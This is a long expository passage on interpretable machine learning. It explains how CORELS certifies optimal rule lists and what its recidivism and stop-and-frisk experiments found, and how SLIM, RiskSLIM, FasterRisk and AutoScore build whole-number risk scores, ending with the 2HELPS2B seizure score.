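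The support bound sets the minimum share of the data that each rule in an optimal list must classify correctly. Deleting a rule saves λ, and at worst the list then misclassifies everyone the rule had classified correctly. If that group is smaller than a share λ of the data, the list is better without the rule. With 100 people and λ at 0.02, every rule in the best list must classify at least two people correctly. The candidate set can therefore safely omit antecedents that capture less than a share λ of the data, since none can belong to an optimal CORELS list. In Bayesian Rule Lists, by contrast, the minimum support is a setting that may exclude a useful rule.

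The permutation bound applies to prefixes that contain the same rules in different orders. These prefixes capture the same people and leave the same people for later rules, so CORELS needs to extend only the one with the lower bound. With 100 antecedents and up to five rules, this reduces the number of prefixes to evaluate from about 9.1 billion to about 390 million. Most of the reduction comes from the last step, because four rules have 24 possible orders and the program adds a fifth rule to only one of them. With 1,000 antecedents and ten rules, the number falls by a factor of about 360,000.

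Another bound uses people whom the antecedents can't tell apart. If two people satisfy exactly the same antecedents but have different outcomes, any list must be wrong about one of them. This is the same conflict in the data that Rivest's algorithm couldn't handle. Suppose that 30 of the 80 people rule A doesn't cover all satisfy the same antecedents, and nine of those 30 are positive. Every list starting with A will make at least nine errors on them, so the bound for these lists rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

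### Storing the search

The program keeps its prefixes in a tree. Each node is a rule, and the path from the root to a node gives a prefix, so lists that begin with the same rules share nodes. Each node also stores the bound of its prefix. When the program extends a prefix by one rule, it only has to count the new rule's errors and add them, plus one penalty, to the stored bound.

A second structure, the symmetry-aware map, is a lookup table with one entry for each set of rules, whatever their order. The entry records the best order found so far and its bound. If the program has stored "A, then C" and then reaches "C, then A", it looks up the set and compares the two bounds. The program discards the new order unless its bound is better, in which case it deletes the old order and everything built on it.

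How much each device helps depends on the data. Angelino and colleagues removed the devices one at a time and timed the program on two of the problems described below.

| Device removed | Recidivism data | Stop-and-frisk data |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 minute | 1.1 minutes |
| taking the prefix with the lowest bound first | 1.1 times as long | 2.0 times |
| support bounds | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
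| lookahead bound | 13.3 times | 1.6 times |
| symmetry-aware map | 8.4 times | over 68 times |
| bound for identical people | over 180 times | 3.8 times |

Without the bound for identical people, the recidivism runs filled about 250 gigabytes of memory and never finished. With every technique in use, the program evaluated about 28 million prefixes on that problem. Trying every list of up to ten rules would have required 5 × 10^20 evaluations, or 21 million years at the same speed. Faster computers also matter, since Angelino and colleagues estimate that their program would have needed 13.5 days in 1984, when CART appeared.

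### Predicting new charges in Broward County

For their main experiment, Angelino and colleagues used records that the news organization ProPublica collected on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Removing incomplete records left 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. The features were sex, age band, number of prior offences and three yes-or-no items about juvenile crime. Combining these in pairs gave about 122 antecedents. They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct more than about 31 errors among the 6,217 people in a training set.

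They used ten-fold cross-validation, and this was the most frequent result.

| Line | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if male and aged 18–20 | new charge |
| 2 | else if aged 21–22 with 2–3 prior offences | new charge |
| 3 | else if more than 3 prior offences | new charge |
| 4 | else | no new charge |

Every rule above the default predicts the same outcome, so their order makes no difference and the list amounts to three conditions joined by "or". The ten training sets produced six different lists, but only two if order is ignored. Seven of the ten produced the three rules above, and the other three also covered people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. In a separate run, the researchers also let the program use conditions about race, but no optimal list included them.

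The average accuracy on the test parts was 66.5%. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tested logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, CART, the scalable version of Bayesian Rule Lists and three other learners. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between methods, and it varied far more between test parts. On this problem, the complete search produced a short list and proved it optimal, but did not measurably improve accuracy over greedy methods.

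Even a list this short is easy to miscopy. The article's opening figure gives the age band in the second rule as 21–23, while the results and the data appendix give 21–22. Rudin's later slides, *Scoring Systems*, give the ages in the first rule as 19–20 instead of 18–20. That change would move an 18-year-old man with no prior offences from "new charge" to "no new charge". Readers can catch such discrepancies because they can see the whole model, but they need the original data to decide which version is right.

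### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Following ProPublica, Angelino and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge, and found that COMPAS was 66.0% accurate on the same test parts. The list's advantage of half a percentage point amounts to three or four people in a test part of about 690, well within the variation between parts. Angelino and colleagues concluded that it is "not clear what value COMPAS scores possess".

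The company behind COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), had already objected to a similar comparison. In 2018, Dressel and Farid reported that a logistic regression with only age and prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that the COMPAS risk model uses six inputs, not 137 as the study had stated, and that most of the questionnaire serves to assess what help a person needs. It also objected that the simple model had not been externally validated. The company took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

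Angelino and colleagues also describe COMPAS as requiring more than 130 answers, so the first criticism applies to them too. It weakens their argument that the score is needlessly long, but it doesn't affect the measured accuracy. Rudin, Wang and Coker, who are critics of COMPAS, accept in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that its score for violent reoffending depends on at most 26 of the 137 variables. They still ask why anyone should collect sensitive answers, such as whether a person's mother was ever arrested, if they aren't needed for the predictions.

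The criticism about validation is harder to dismiss, because the list was trained and tested on data from Broward County from the same two years. The results therefore don't establish how the list would perform in another state. Overfitting is not a serious concern, since cross-validation kept the test people out of the training data and the average training accuracy never exceeded the test accuracy by more than about a percentage point. The comparison with COMPAS also reduces its ten levels to yes or no, which ignores any information in the difference between a 5 and a 10.

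An error in the data affects both models. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Its two-year data set therefore kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Correcting the mistake lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The 46% rate in the CORELS experiment suggests that the experiment used the faulty data. In the corrected data, predicting "no" for everyone would be right 63.8% of the time, and finding out how much either model improves on that would require repeating the experiment.

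Readability did help with the argument about race. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones and wrongly cleared white defendants more often. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* answered that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Angelino and colleagues found the same pattern of errors in their own list, which does not use race. The list contains only age, sex and prior offences, so they could suggest that the pattern arose because black people in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people. They claim that people can argue about the list's fairness more easily, not that the list is fair.

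Northpointe also argued that its critics confused a simple model with a simple method, since branch-and-bound is hard to follow. Rudin and colleagues replied that only the model has to be readable, because it alone makes the predictions. A readable model is enough for auditing a prediction, but a reader who wants to know whether the list is optimal has to trust the program or run it again. Rudin and colleagues also said that they do not recommend using the list. They saw it as evidence that a secret model had no visible advantage in accuracy.

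The two sides also disagreed about who can inspect COMPAS. Northpointe said every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this excludes the person being scored. Outsiders had relied on an equation in the company's guide for practitioners, which showed risk as a weighted sum that included age. When Rudin and colleagues found that the Florida scores did not depend on age in that way, Northpointe replied that the equation was only an informal description.

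### Predicting weapons in police searches

Angelino and colleagues also used two sets of records from New York's stop-and-frisk policy to predict whether officers would find a weapon on a person they frisked or searched. Officers found one in 3.3% of the 325,800 searches in the larger set, from 2008 to 2012, and in about 5% of the 29,595 searches in the smaller set, from 2014.

Plain accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a model that always predicts "no weapon" would be right about 97% of the time in the larger set. The researchers therefore repeated the records of stops that found a weapon in the training data until the two outcomes were about equally common, and left the test data unchanged. One list for the 2014 data predicts a weapon if the stop took place on transit authority property, or if the officer gave a suspicious bulge or object as the reason, and predicts "no weapon"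 otherwise.

On the larger data set, they compared CORELS with a scoring rule that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2016. The rule gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for sights and sounds of criminal activity, and predicts a weapon when the total reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 2 or more, it found less than 25% of the weapons. With a threshold of 1, it found many more but required searching over 30% of the people. The CORELS lists all found at least 40% of the weapons, and some found more than half, while searching well under 25% of the people. The scoring rule has few usable thresholds because its points are coarse, and the lists offered trade-offs between the ones those thresholds allow.

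Compared with seven other learning algorithms on the 2014 data, CORELS found a middling share of the weapons and raised relatively few false alarms. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost found the most weapons but raised the most false alarms. Which model is better depends on how many fruitless searches are acceptable for each weapon found.

The smaller data set also shows how the penalty affects the time needed for a proof. The stock here contained 46 antecedents.

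| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

In each case the program found the best list long before it could prove that no other list was better. A user who stops early still has a usable list, and the bounds on the remaining prefixes limit how much better any other list could be.

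### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to one training set, one set of mined antecedents, one value of λ and one set of cut-offs. Changing any of these can change the best list. With λ at 0.02, for instance, every training set in the recidivism experiment produced a list with a single rule, which predicted a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues also replaced ProPublica's age bands, which grouped everyone under 25 together, with finer ones. No search using the original bands could have produced a list with the condition "aged 21–22". The proof takes the cut-offs chosen during data preparation as given.

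If the certified best list within those limits is too inaccurate, a longer search will not help, and the researcher needs different antecedents, a smaller penalty or another kind of model. Other lists may tie with the certified list, and many may be almost as good. The certificate also does not guarantee accuracy on new people. A list can be provably optimal for records that contain a mistake, as with the faulty ProPublica data.

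The objective also treats all errors as equally serious, which can make it a poor fit for medicine. In the seven-line stroke list from Bayesian Rule Lists, only the first line has a risk above 50%. Separating the other six would not reduce the number of errors CORELS counts, because they would all predict "no stroke", and each extra rule would add a penalty. A patient with a 47.8% risk would therefore get the same answer as one with a 4.6% risk. A user can calculate the proportion of positive cases on each line afterwards, but the rules are not optimized to separate those proportions.

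Angelino and colleagues state that their models "cannot be used for policy-making" because they are not causal and leave out the costs of true and false positives and of gathering information. The repeated records in the stop-and-frisk experiment still gave the two kinds of error different weights. In the larger data set, one missed weapon counted as much as about 29 fruitless searches. That ratio reflects how rare weapons were in the data, and nobody chose it as a fair trade-off.

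CORELS can handle many cases, but it may have difficulty completing a proof of optimality when the data have many relevant features that are closely correlated. Angelino and colleagues designed it for about 1,000 antecedents and treat ten rules as a rough upper limit for a readable list.

### Optimal trees and faster solvers

A rule list is a decision tree in which one side of each branch ends immediately. The proof is hard to extend to trees in general because many differently arranged trees make the same predictions. Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

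Hu, Rudin and Seltzer took on this problem in 2019 with OSDT (Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), a successor to CORELS. In 2020, a group that included Rudin and Seltzer introduced GOSDT, a more general and scalable version. Both penalize the number of leaves, the endpoints of the tree, much as CORELS penalizes rules. Once the first question in a tree has divided the people into two groups, the best subtree for one group does not depend on the other. A program can therefore save work by solving the two parts separately and reusing the answer whenever the same group comes up again, a technique known as dynamic programming.

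More recent solvers change the search in different ways. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) combines exact search with greedy splitting, which is faster but no longer guarantees the best tree. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) works directly with measurements such as age, so its search also covers the cut-offs. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) reorganizes the calculations so that graphics processors can do many at once. Its solver also outperformed specialized dynamic-programming methods on an ordinary processor.

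Rule lists have had fewer new solvers. In September 2026, Babbar and colleagues still described the 2017 work as the only work to fully optimize rule lists with this type of search. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2021 alternative that translates the problem into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver. It minimizes the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules, so two short rules may add less to the total than one long one. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) introduced SamRuLe, which learns from a random sample of the data. Its lists came very close to the CORELS optimum even when the sample was orders of magnitude smaller than the full data set.

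Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, adapted CORELS into HybridCORELS, which works alongside an opaque model. A rule list handles some cases and passes the rest to the opaque model, which replaces the default rule. The user sets the minimum share of cases that the list must handle. The combination matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the opaque model alone. However, the certificate of optimality covers only the list, and people whom no rule captures get a prediction they cannot trace.

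How much accuracy the search gains is uncertain. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez cite the OSDT paper for the finding that greedy methods often prove optimal or nearly so when compared with the true optimum. The recidivism experiment agrees with this, since CART did about as well as CORELS, but on the stroke data CART did much worse than the Bayesian list. Without an optimal solver, a researcher can't tell whether a greedy method's result is close to optimal.

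## From regression weights to whole-number risk scores

In the seven-line stroke list, the 78-year-old woman's hypertension and diabetes made no difference to her estimated risk, whereas a risk score counts every item. CHADS2 uses points chosen by judgement, but many researchers who want to learn points from data begin with logistic regression, which gives each input a decimal weight. It is hard to turn those weights into small whole numbers without making the predictions much worse.

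### How the lasso removes inputs

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimize the average logistic loss. For one patient with weighted sum s, the loss is ln(1 + e^−s) if the outcome occurred and ln(1 + e^s) if it did not. A predicted risk of 90% gives a loss of 0.105 if the outcome occurs and 2.303 if it doesn't. Minimizing this loss alone gives nearly every input a nonzero weight, even if it contributes little.

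The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds the L1 penalty and minimizes

average logistic loss + C × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

Moving a weight away from zero by a small amount d adds C × d to the penalty and lowers the loss by about d times the slope of the loss at zero. If that slope is less than C, the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, so the weight stays at exactly zero. Ridge regression has no such threshold because it penalizes the squares of the weights, and the square of a very small weight is almost nothing. It therefore shrinks weights but rarely sets any to exactly zero.

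If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and the loss is close to a parabola, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. With a shift of 0.2, weights of 0.15, 0.69, 0.71 and 1.60 become 0, 0.49, 0.51 and 1.40. The nonzero weights are still decimals, because the penalty does not favour whole numbers, and they are smaller than they would be without the penalty. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *FasterRisk* that a penalty strong enough to produce a very short model distorts the remaining weights and makes the predictions worse, even before rounding.

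### Scaling and rounding

The best-known points charts come from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. The study's risk models estimate, for example, a person's chance of developing coronary heart disease in the next ten years. Sullivan's *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models* (2004) dates these models to the 1960s. Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino (2004) described a system for turning such models into points that doctors and patients can add up without a calculator.

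The maker of a points chart divides each measurement into bands and picks a typical value for each, such as 62 for ages 60 to 64. The maker also decides how much one point is worth, often the effect of five years of age. To find a band's points, the maker multiplies the difference between its typical value and the reference band's by the regression weight, divides by the value of one point, and rounds. The regression formula then gives a risk for each total. For example, if the weight for age is 0.05 per year, a point based on five years is worth 0.25. If the weight for smoking is 0.60, smoking comes to 2.4 points, which rounds to 2, so the chart understates its effect by a sixth.

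Grouping values into bands also loses information. In a Framingham chart for men from the American Academy of Family Physicians, a systolic blood pressure of 130 to 139 gets one point, 140 to 159 gets two and 160 or more gets three, unless the diastolic pressure earns more. Pressures of 139 and 140 therefore differ by a point, while 140 and 159 count the same. A study reported by Health Imaging in *Simplified Framingham risk score could misclassify millions* found that the points version may underestimate risk for millions of Americans, compared with the original formula.

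Rounding can distort a model more when its weights are small. The table shows the three lasso weights above multiplied by different numbers and then rounded.

| Multiplier | Weights after scaling | Points | Points divided by the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.51, 1.40 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.98, 1.02, 2.80 | 1, 1, 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 1.50 |
| 3.57 | 1.75, 1.82, 5.00 | 2, 2, 5 | 0.56, 0.56, 1.40 |

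Without scaling, one of two inputs with almost the same effect rounds to zero, while the other gets as many points as an input with nearly three times its weight. Doubling the weights first keeps all three inputs in roughly the right proportion. A larger multiplier usually reduces the rounding error further, but the points become larger and harder to add. In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, Ustun and Rudin (2015) cite SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, whose makers generally multiplied the weights by 10 before rounding. That choice is a convention, and a different multiplier might have given a better score.

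### SLIM

Ustun and Rudin proposed skipping the decimals and searching the whole numbers directly. Their Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM) minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + C × number of items + ε × sum of the points, ignoring signs

The first two terms match the CORELS objective, with items in place of rules. The last term is so small that it only breaks ties. For example, if giving two items one point each or two points each leads to the same predictions, the program selects one point each. The points usually range from −10 to 10. The review *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) notes that SLIM counts errors and items directly, while most statistical methods minimize smoother substitutes. Direct counting makes the problem harder, but general-purpose integer programming solvers can handle it at moderate sizes.

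The sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a score to screen patients for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. It had records of 1,922 patients, 77% of whom had the condition, with 33 yes-or-no features for each. The doctors required that the score raise false alarms for at most 20% of people without apnoea, have at most five items, and include no item that contradicted known medical relationships. Ustun and Rudin entered these requirements as constraints, and after an hour of computing they had this score.

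| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A total above 1 predicts apnoea. In ten-fold cross-validation, the score detected 61.4% of apnoea cases and raised false alarms for 20.9% of people without it. The false-alarm rate was slightly over the limit because the limit applies only to the training data. Ridge regression detected 66.0% of cases with a similar false-alarm rate, but it used 30 features.

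The best lasso model that met all three requirements was 0.13 × snoring + 0.12 × hypertension − 0.26 × female − 0.17. It detected only 29.3% of cases and wrongly flagged 8.6% of non-cases. Part of the difference from SLIM comes from the models' different decision thresholds, but SLIM also did better when Ustun and Rudin compared the two methods across the full range of false-alarm rates. Rounding the lasso weights to the nearest whole number would have made them all zero.

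The doctors also put the score into words, but their version does not always match the table. It predicts apnoea for a woman if her body mass index is at least 40 and she has hypertension or is at least 60. A hypothetical 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 has 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so the score predicts apnoea but the verbal rule does not. Anyone can find this error by hand, but a clinic that adopted the verbal rule would be using a model that nobody had tested.

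On eight public data sets, SLIM often needed fewer items than the lasso for the same accuracy. Both methods classified every mushroom correctly as edible or poisonous, SLIM with seven items and the lasso with 21. On breast biopsies, both had an error of 3.4%, SLIM with two items and the lasso with nine. On spam email, SLIM's error was 6.3% and the lasso's was 10.0%, but SLIM used 34 items, which is too many to add up comfortably. The restriction to whole numbers reduced SLIM's accuracy most in larger models.

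### RiskSLIM and the proof of optimality

Like CORELS, SLIM predicts only yes or no, which is a drawback in medicine. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, therefore replaced the count of errors with the logistic loss. Their RiskSLIM method minimizes

average logistic loss + C × number of items

over whole-number points, usually from −5 to 5. The risk for each total is 1/(1 + e^−(total + intercept)), where the intercept is another whole number. Users can add further requirements, such as at most three age cut-offs, or an item for men or for women but not both.

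RiskSLIM uses cutting planes to find the best score. Suppose, for example, that a score has a single item worth w points, from −5 to 5, and that 70 of the 100 patients with that item have the outcome. Ignoring the penalty and the intercept, the average loss for these patients is 0.7 ln(1 + e^−w) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^w). This is a bowl-shaped curve, so each tangent touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. The program approximates the curve with a few tangents, which are simpler to minimize. At each step, it finds the value of w that has the lowest loss under this approximation, then adds the curve's tangent at that value.

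| Step | w | Actual loss | New tangent | Lowest loss the tangents allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 − 0.200w | −0.307, at w = 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.507 | 0.040 + 0.293w | 0.493, at w = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.582 + 0.031w | 0.613, at w = 1 |

After step 2, the best loss found is 0.693, and the tangents show that no value of w can bring the loss below 0.493. The optimality gap is the difference between these two numbers divided by the first, or 29%. In step 3, the best loss falls to 0.613 and the lower limit rises to the same number, so the gap is zero. This proves that one point is the best choice.

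With many items, the tangents become planes in many dimensions, and finding the lowest whole-number point among them is itself hard. On an artificial data set with 20 features, the basic algorithm stalled at its 86th step and had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version runs a single branch-and-bound search. It solves an easier problem that allows decimal weights, and if a weight comes out as 1.4, it splits the search into scores with at most one point for that item and scores with at least two. It adds a tangent only when all the weights come out whole. On the same data, this version found a score within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and the best score in just under four hours. Computing time increases little with more patients but can increase greatly with more features.

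Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with two common ways of rounding a penalized regression model. Plain rounding takes each weight to the nearest whole number, and rescaled rounding first multiplies the weights so that the largest becomes 5. Every score had at most five items. Each cell gives the AUC in cross-validation, then the calibration error (the average difference between predicted and observed risk).

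| Prediction | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | RiskSLIM | RiskSLIM's optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.854, 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer from a mammogram | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.843, 5.0% | 0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.890, 22.1% | 0.951, 8.0% | 0.989, 1.8% | 0% |
| Arrest after leaving prison | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.699, 2.4% | 3.9% |
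| Spam email | 0.620, 15.0% | 0.875, 29.5% | 0.928, 11.7% | 27.8% |
| New account after a marketing call | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.760, 1.3% | 3.5% |

In the final model for marketing calls, plain rounding turned every weight into zero, so everyone had the same predicted risk of 11.9%. Its calibration error was small only because this was close to the 11.3% of people who did open an account, so a useless model can have a low calibration error.

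Rescaled rounding ranked people fairly well but gave badly wrong risks. Some of that error is avoidable, because Ustun and Rudin calculated the risks from the scaled-up points without correcting for the scaling. Refitting the risks afterwards improved calibration, but some higher totals still had lower observed risks than the totals below them. Rounding did much better when they applied it to 1,100 regression models per data set, adjusted the points one at a time to reduce the loss, and kept the best score. That score matched RiskSLIM's AUC for income and marketing calls, but without proof that no better score existed.

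RiskSLIM ran for at most 20 minutes on each problem. The 27.8% gap for spam means that another five-item score might have a loss as low as 0.252, compared with 0.349 for the one RiskSLIM found. As with CORELS, the proof of optimality applies only to the training data. On mammograms, rescaled rounding had a slightly higher AUC in cross-validation than the certified optimum.

### FasterRisk

RiskSLIM uses regression weights as points, so each point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. An input that raises the odds by 40% must therefore get either 0 points, which ignores it, or at least 1 point, which greatly overstates its effect. FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the total by a multiplier m before calculating the risk. The user still sees whole numbers from −5 to 5, and only the table that converts totals to risks changes.

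FasterRisk begins with a beam search for a short model with decimal weights. It tries each feature alone and keeps the ten best models, then tries adding every other feature to each of them and again keeps the ten best, repeating this until the models reach the size the user wants. A greedy search would keep only one model at each stage. FasterRisk doesn't use an L1 penalty, which would shrink the weights, because the limit on the number of features already keeps the model short.

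The program then builds a pool of alternatives by swapping one feature of the best model for another and refitting the weights. With the usual setting, it keeps those whose loss is at most 30% higher than the best model's. Liu and colleagues call this pool a Rashomon set, although single swaps cannot reach every model that performs nearly as well as the best one.

Finally, it converts each model in the pool to points. It tries about 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the one that makes the largest weight 5. In the rounding example, that top multiplier would be 3.57. For each multiplier, it rounds one weight at a time, choosing the weight and direction that do the least harm given the weights it has already rounded. If rounding one weight up makes the predicted risks too high, it can round another down to compensate. Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how much this procedure can increase the loss.

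Here are two scores from the same pool, for predicting whether a breast lesion is cancerous in patients who had a biopsy.

| Item | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Total at which the risk is 50% | 2 | 3 |
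| AUC on test data | 0.853 | 0.859 |

Suppose a 67-year-old woman has an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated. She gets 1 point and a risk of 42.4% on the first score, and 4 points and a risk of 57.9% on the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts choose the model from the pool that best fits their knowledge, and an expert may well have a view on whether oval shape should count. But the choice changes this patient's estimated risk by 15.5 percentage points, and the test data give almost no reason to prefer either score.

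FasterRisk had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM and several rounding methods on six data sets. This is consistent with RiskSLIM's certificates, because the multiplier allows scores outside RiskSLIM's search. FasterRisk finished within minutes, while RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute limit on scores with more than four items for income, more than two for the COMPAS data and more than one for a set of credit applications. Extending the limit to an hour did not eliminate the difference in AUC. The tradeoff for this speed is that FasterRisk does not prove that its result is the best possible.

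### AutoScore and additive models

AutoScore keeps the traditional conversion but automates the steps around it. Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *AutoScore*, divide the work into six stages:

1. A random forest ranks the variables by how much they help to separate the outcomes.
2. The program cuts each measurement into at most five bands, by default at the 5th, 20th, 80th and 95th percentiles.
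3. Logistic regression gives each band a weight, with the lowest-risk band of each variable at zero. The program divides all the weights by the smallest one and rounds them.
4. The user plots the AUC against the number of variables and chooses where to stop.
5. Clinicians adjust the cut-offs to familiar values, and the program recalculates the points.
6. The program tests the finished score on data it has not used.

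Xie and colleagues tried this on 44,918 intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital, 8.8% of which ended in death. They chose nine variables, including age, heart rate, temperature and blood lactate.

| Model | Variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24 | 0.809 |
| AutoScore | 12 | 0.789 |
| Random forest | 9 | 0.785 |
| AutoScore | 9 | 0.780 |
| Logistic regression | 24 | 0.778 |
| Lasso | 17 | 0.772 |

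The confidence intervals extend about 0.015 on either side, so the differences among the last five models are small. AutoScore probably performed about as well as regressions on many more variables because its bands can represent risks that rise at both ends of a measurement's range. Temperature, for example, gets no points between 36.5 and 37.5 °C, 12 points below 36 °C and 9 points from 38 °C upwards. The regression models give each measurement a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the measurement increases.

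Dividing by the smallest weight keeps the rounding errors small, but it produces large points. The nine-variable score runs from 0 to 162, and its user must find the right band in nine tables and add nine numbers, several of which have two digits. The scale also depends on the smallest weight. The best cut-off was 48 points with nine variables and 130 with twelve. Liu and colleagues also tested AutoScore, and on some data sets it did so badly that they moved its results to an appendix to keep their graphs readable. AutoScore may therefore not work as well on other problems as it did in intensive care.

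A later protocol, *A universal AutoScore framework to develop interpretable scoring systems*, extends the method to survival times and to outcomes with several ordered levels. More recently, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared several of these score-learning methods with their AgentScore system, which builds checklists where each item is worth one point.

AutoScore's tables are a coarse version of a generalized additive model, which gives each variable a curve instead of a single weight and adds up the results. Explainable Boosting Machines, a popular modern form, build the curves from many small decision trees and may add terms for pairs of variables. Liu and colleagues note that additive models can be as accurate as the best machine-learning methods. They are also easy to audit, since a doctor can look at the curve for temperature and object to a dip at 39 °C. But to make a prediction,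 the user has to read a decimal value off every curve, add the values and convert the sum to a probability, which in practice requires software.

### 2HELPS2B, a learned score for seizure risk

One score built with RiskSLIM estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so staff can detect them only with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Continuous EEG finds more of these seizures than short recordings do, but it takes a lot of staff time, and a hospital with few machines may have to make one patient wait while it monitors another. Doctors therefore want to know early which patients are likely to have a seizure.

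Ustun and Rudin worked on this problem with Massachusetts General Hospital. Their data had 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals and 87 possible inputs, covering medical history, symptoms and EEG patterns. In 12.5% of cases, the patient had a seizure in the next 24 hours. The doctors wanted a score with at most six items and reliable risk estimates, because they might choose different drugs at different risk levels. They also required the sign of every item to agree with medical knowledge. The resulting score is called 2HELPS2B, a mnemonic for its items.

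| Part of the name | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | epileptiform discharges, abnormal bursts typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| L | any of three specified patterns, two of them on one side of the brain | 1 |
| P | patterns with fast or sharp activity on top of them | 1 |
| S | an earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

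| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

The risks come from the formula with an intercept of −3. A patient who has had a seizure before and whose EEG shows one of the three specified patterns at 2.5 hertz has 3 points and a risk of 50%. Adding the points is easy, but neurologists need extensive training to recognize the patterns.

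In cross-validation, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. A logistic regression with decimal weights and 29 inputs had an AUC of 0.844 on the same data, 0.025 higher than the short score.

The doctors later asked whether a simpler version would do, since some items require checking many patterns. Ustun and Rudin added about 20 constraints, including a limit of four items, and RiskSLIM found the best possible score in under 20 minutes. That score had an AUC of 0.801, compared with about 0.75 for the best rounded score that met the same constraints. Someone who had tried only rounding might have concluded that the doctors' requirements were too strict. A five-item version reached 0.816, but the doctors decided the improvement was not worth the extra time at the EEG screen. The certificates were useful here because they showed how much each requirement reduced accuracy.

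*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025) cites several later studies that validated the six-item score in emergency departments and intensive care units, among patients with critical illness or acute brain injury. The 2025 study applied the score to routine EEGs because many hospitals use little continuous monitoring. This changes the input as well as the setting, since a pattern has less time to appear in a short recording.

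Doctors could use a low score to end monitoring early. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025) notes that long recordings can be uncomfortable for patients and that staff often have to adjust the electrodes. Hospitals are nevertheless using long recordings more, and US Medicare claims for long-term video EEG more than doubled in five years.

Shorter monitoring for low-risk patients would save staff time, but it is less clear how much any patient gains from longer monitoring. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients had either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures and related abnormalities, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months.

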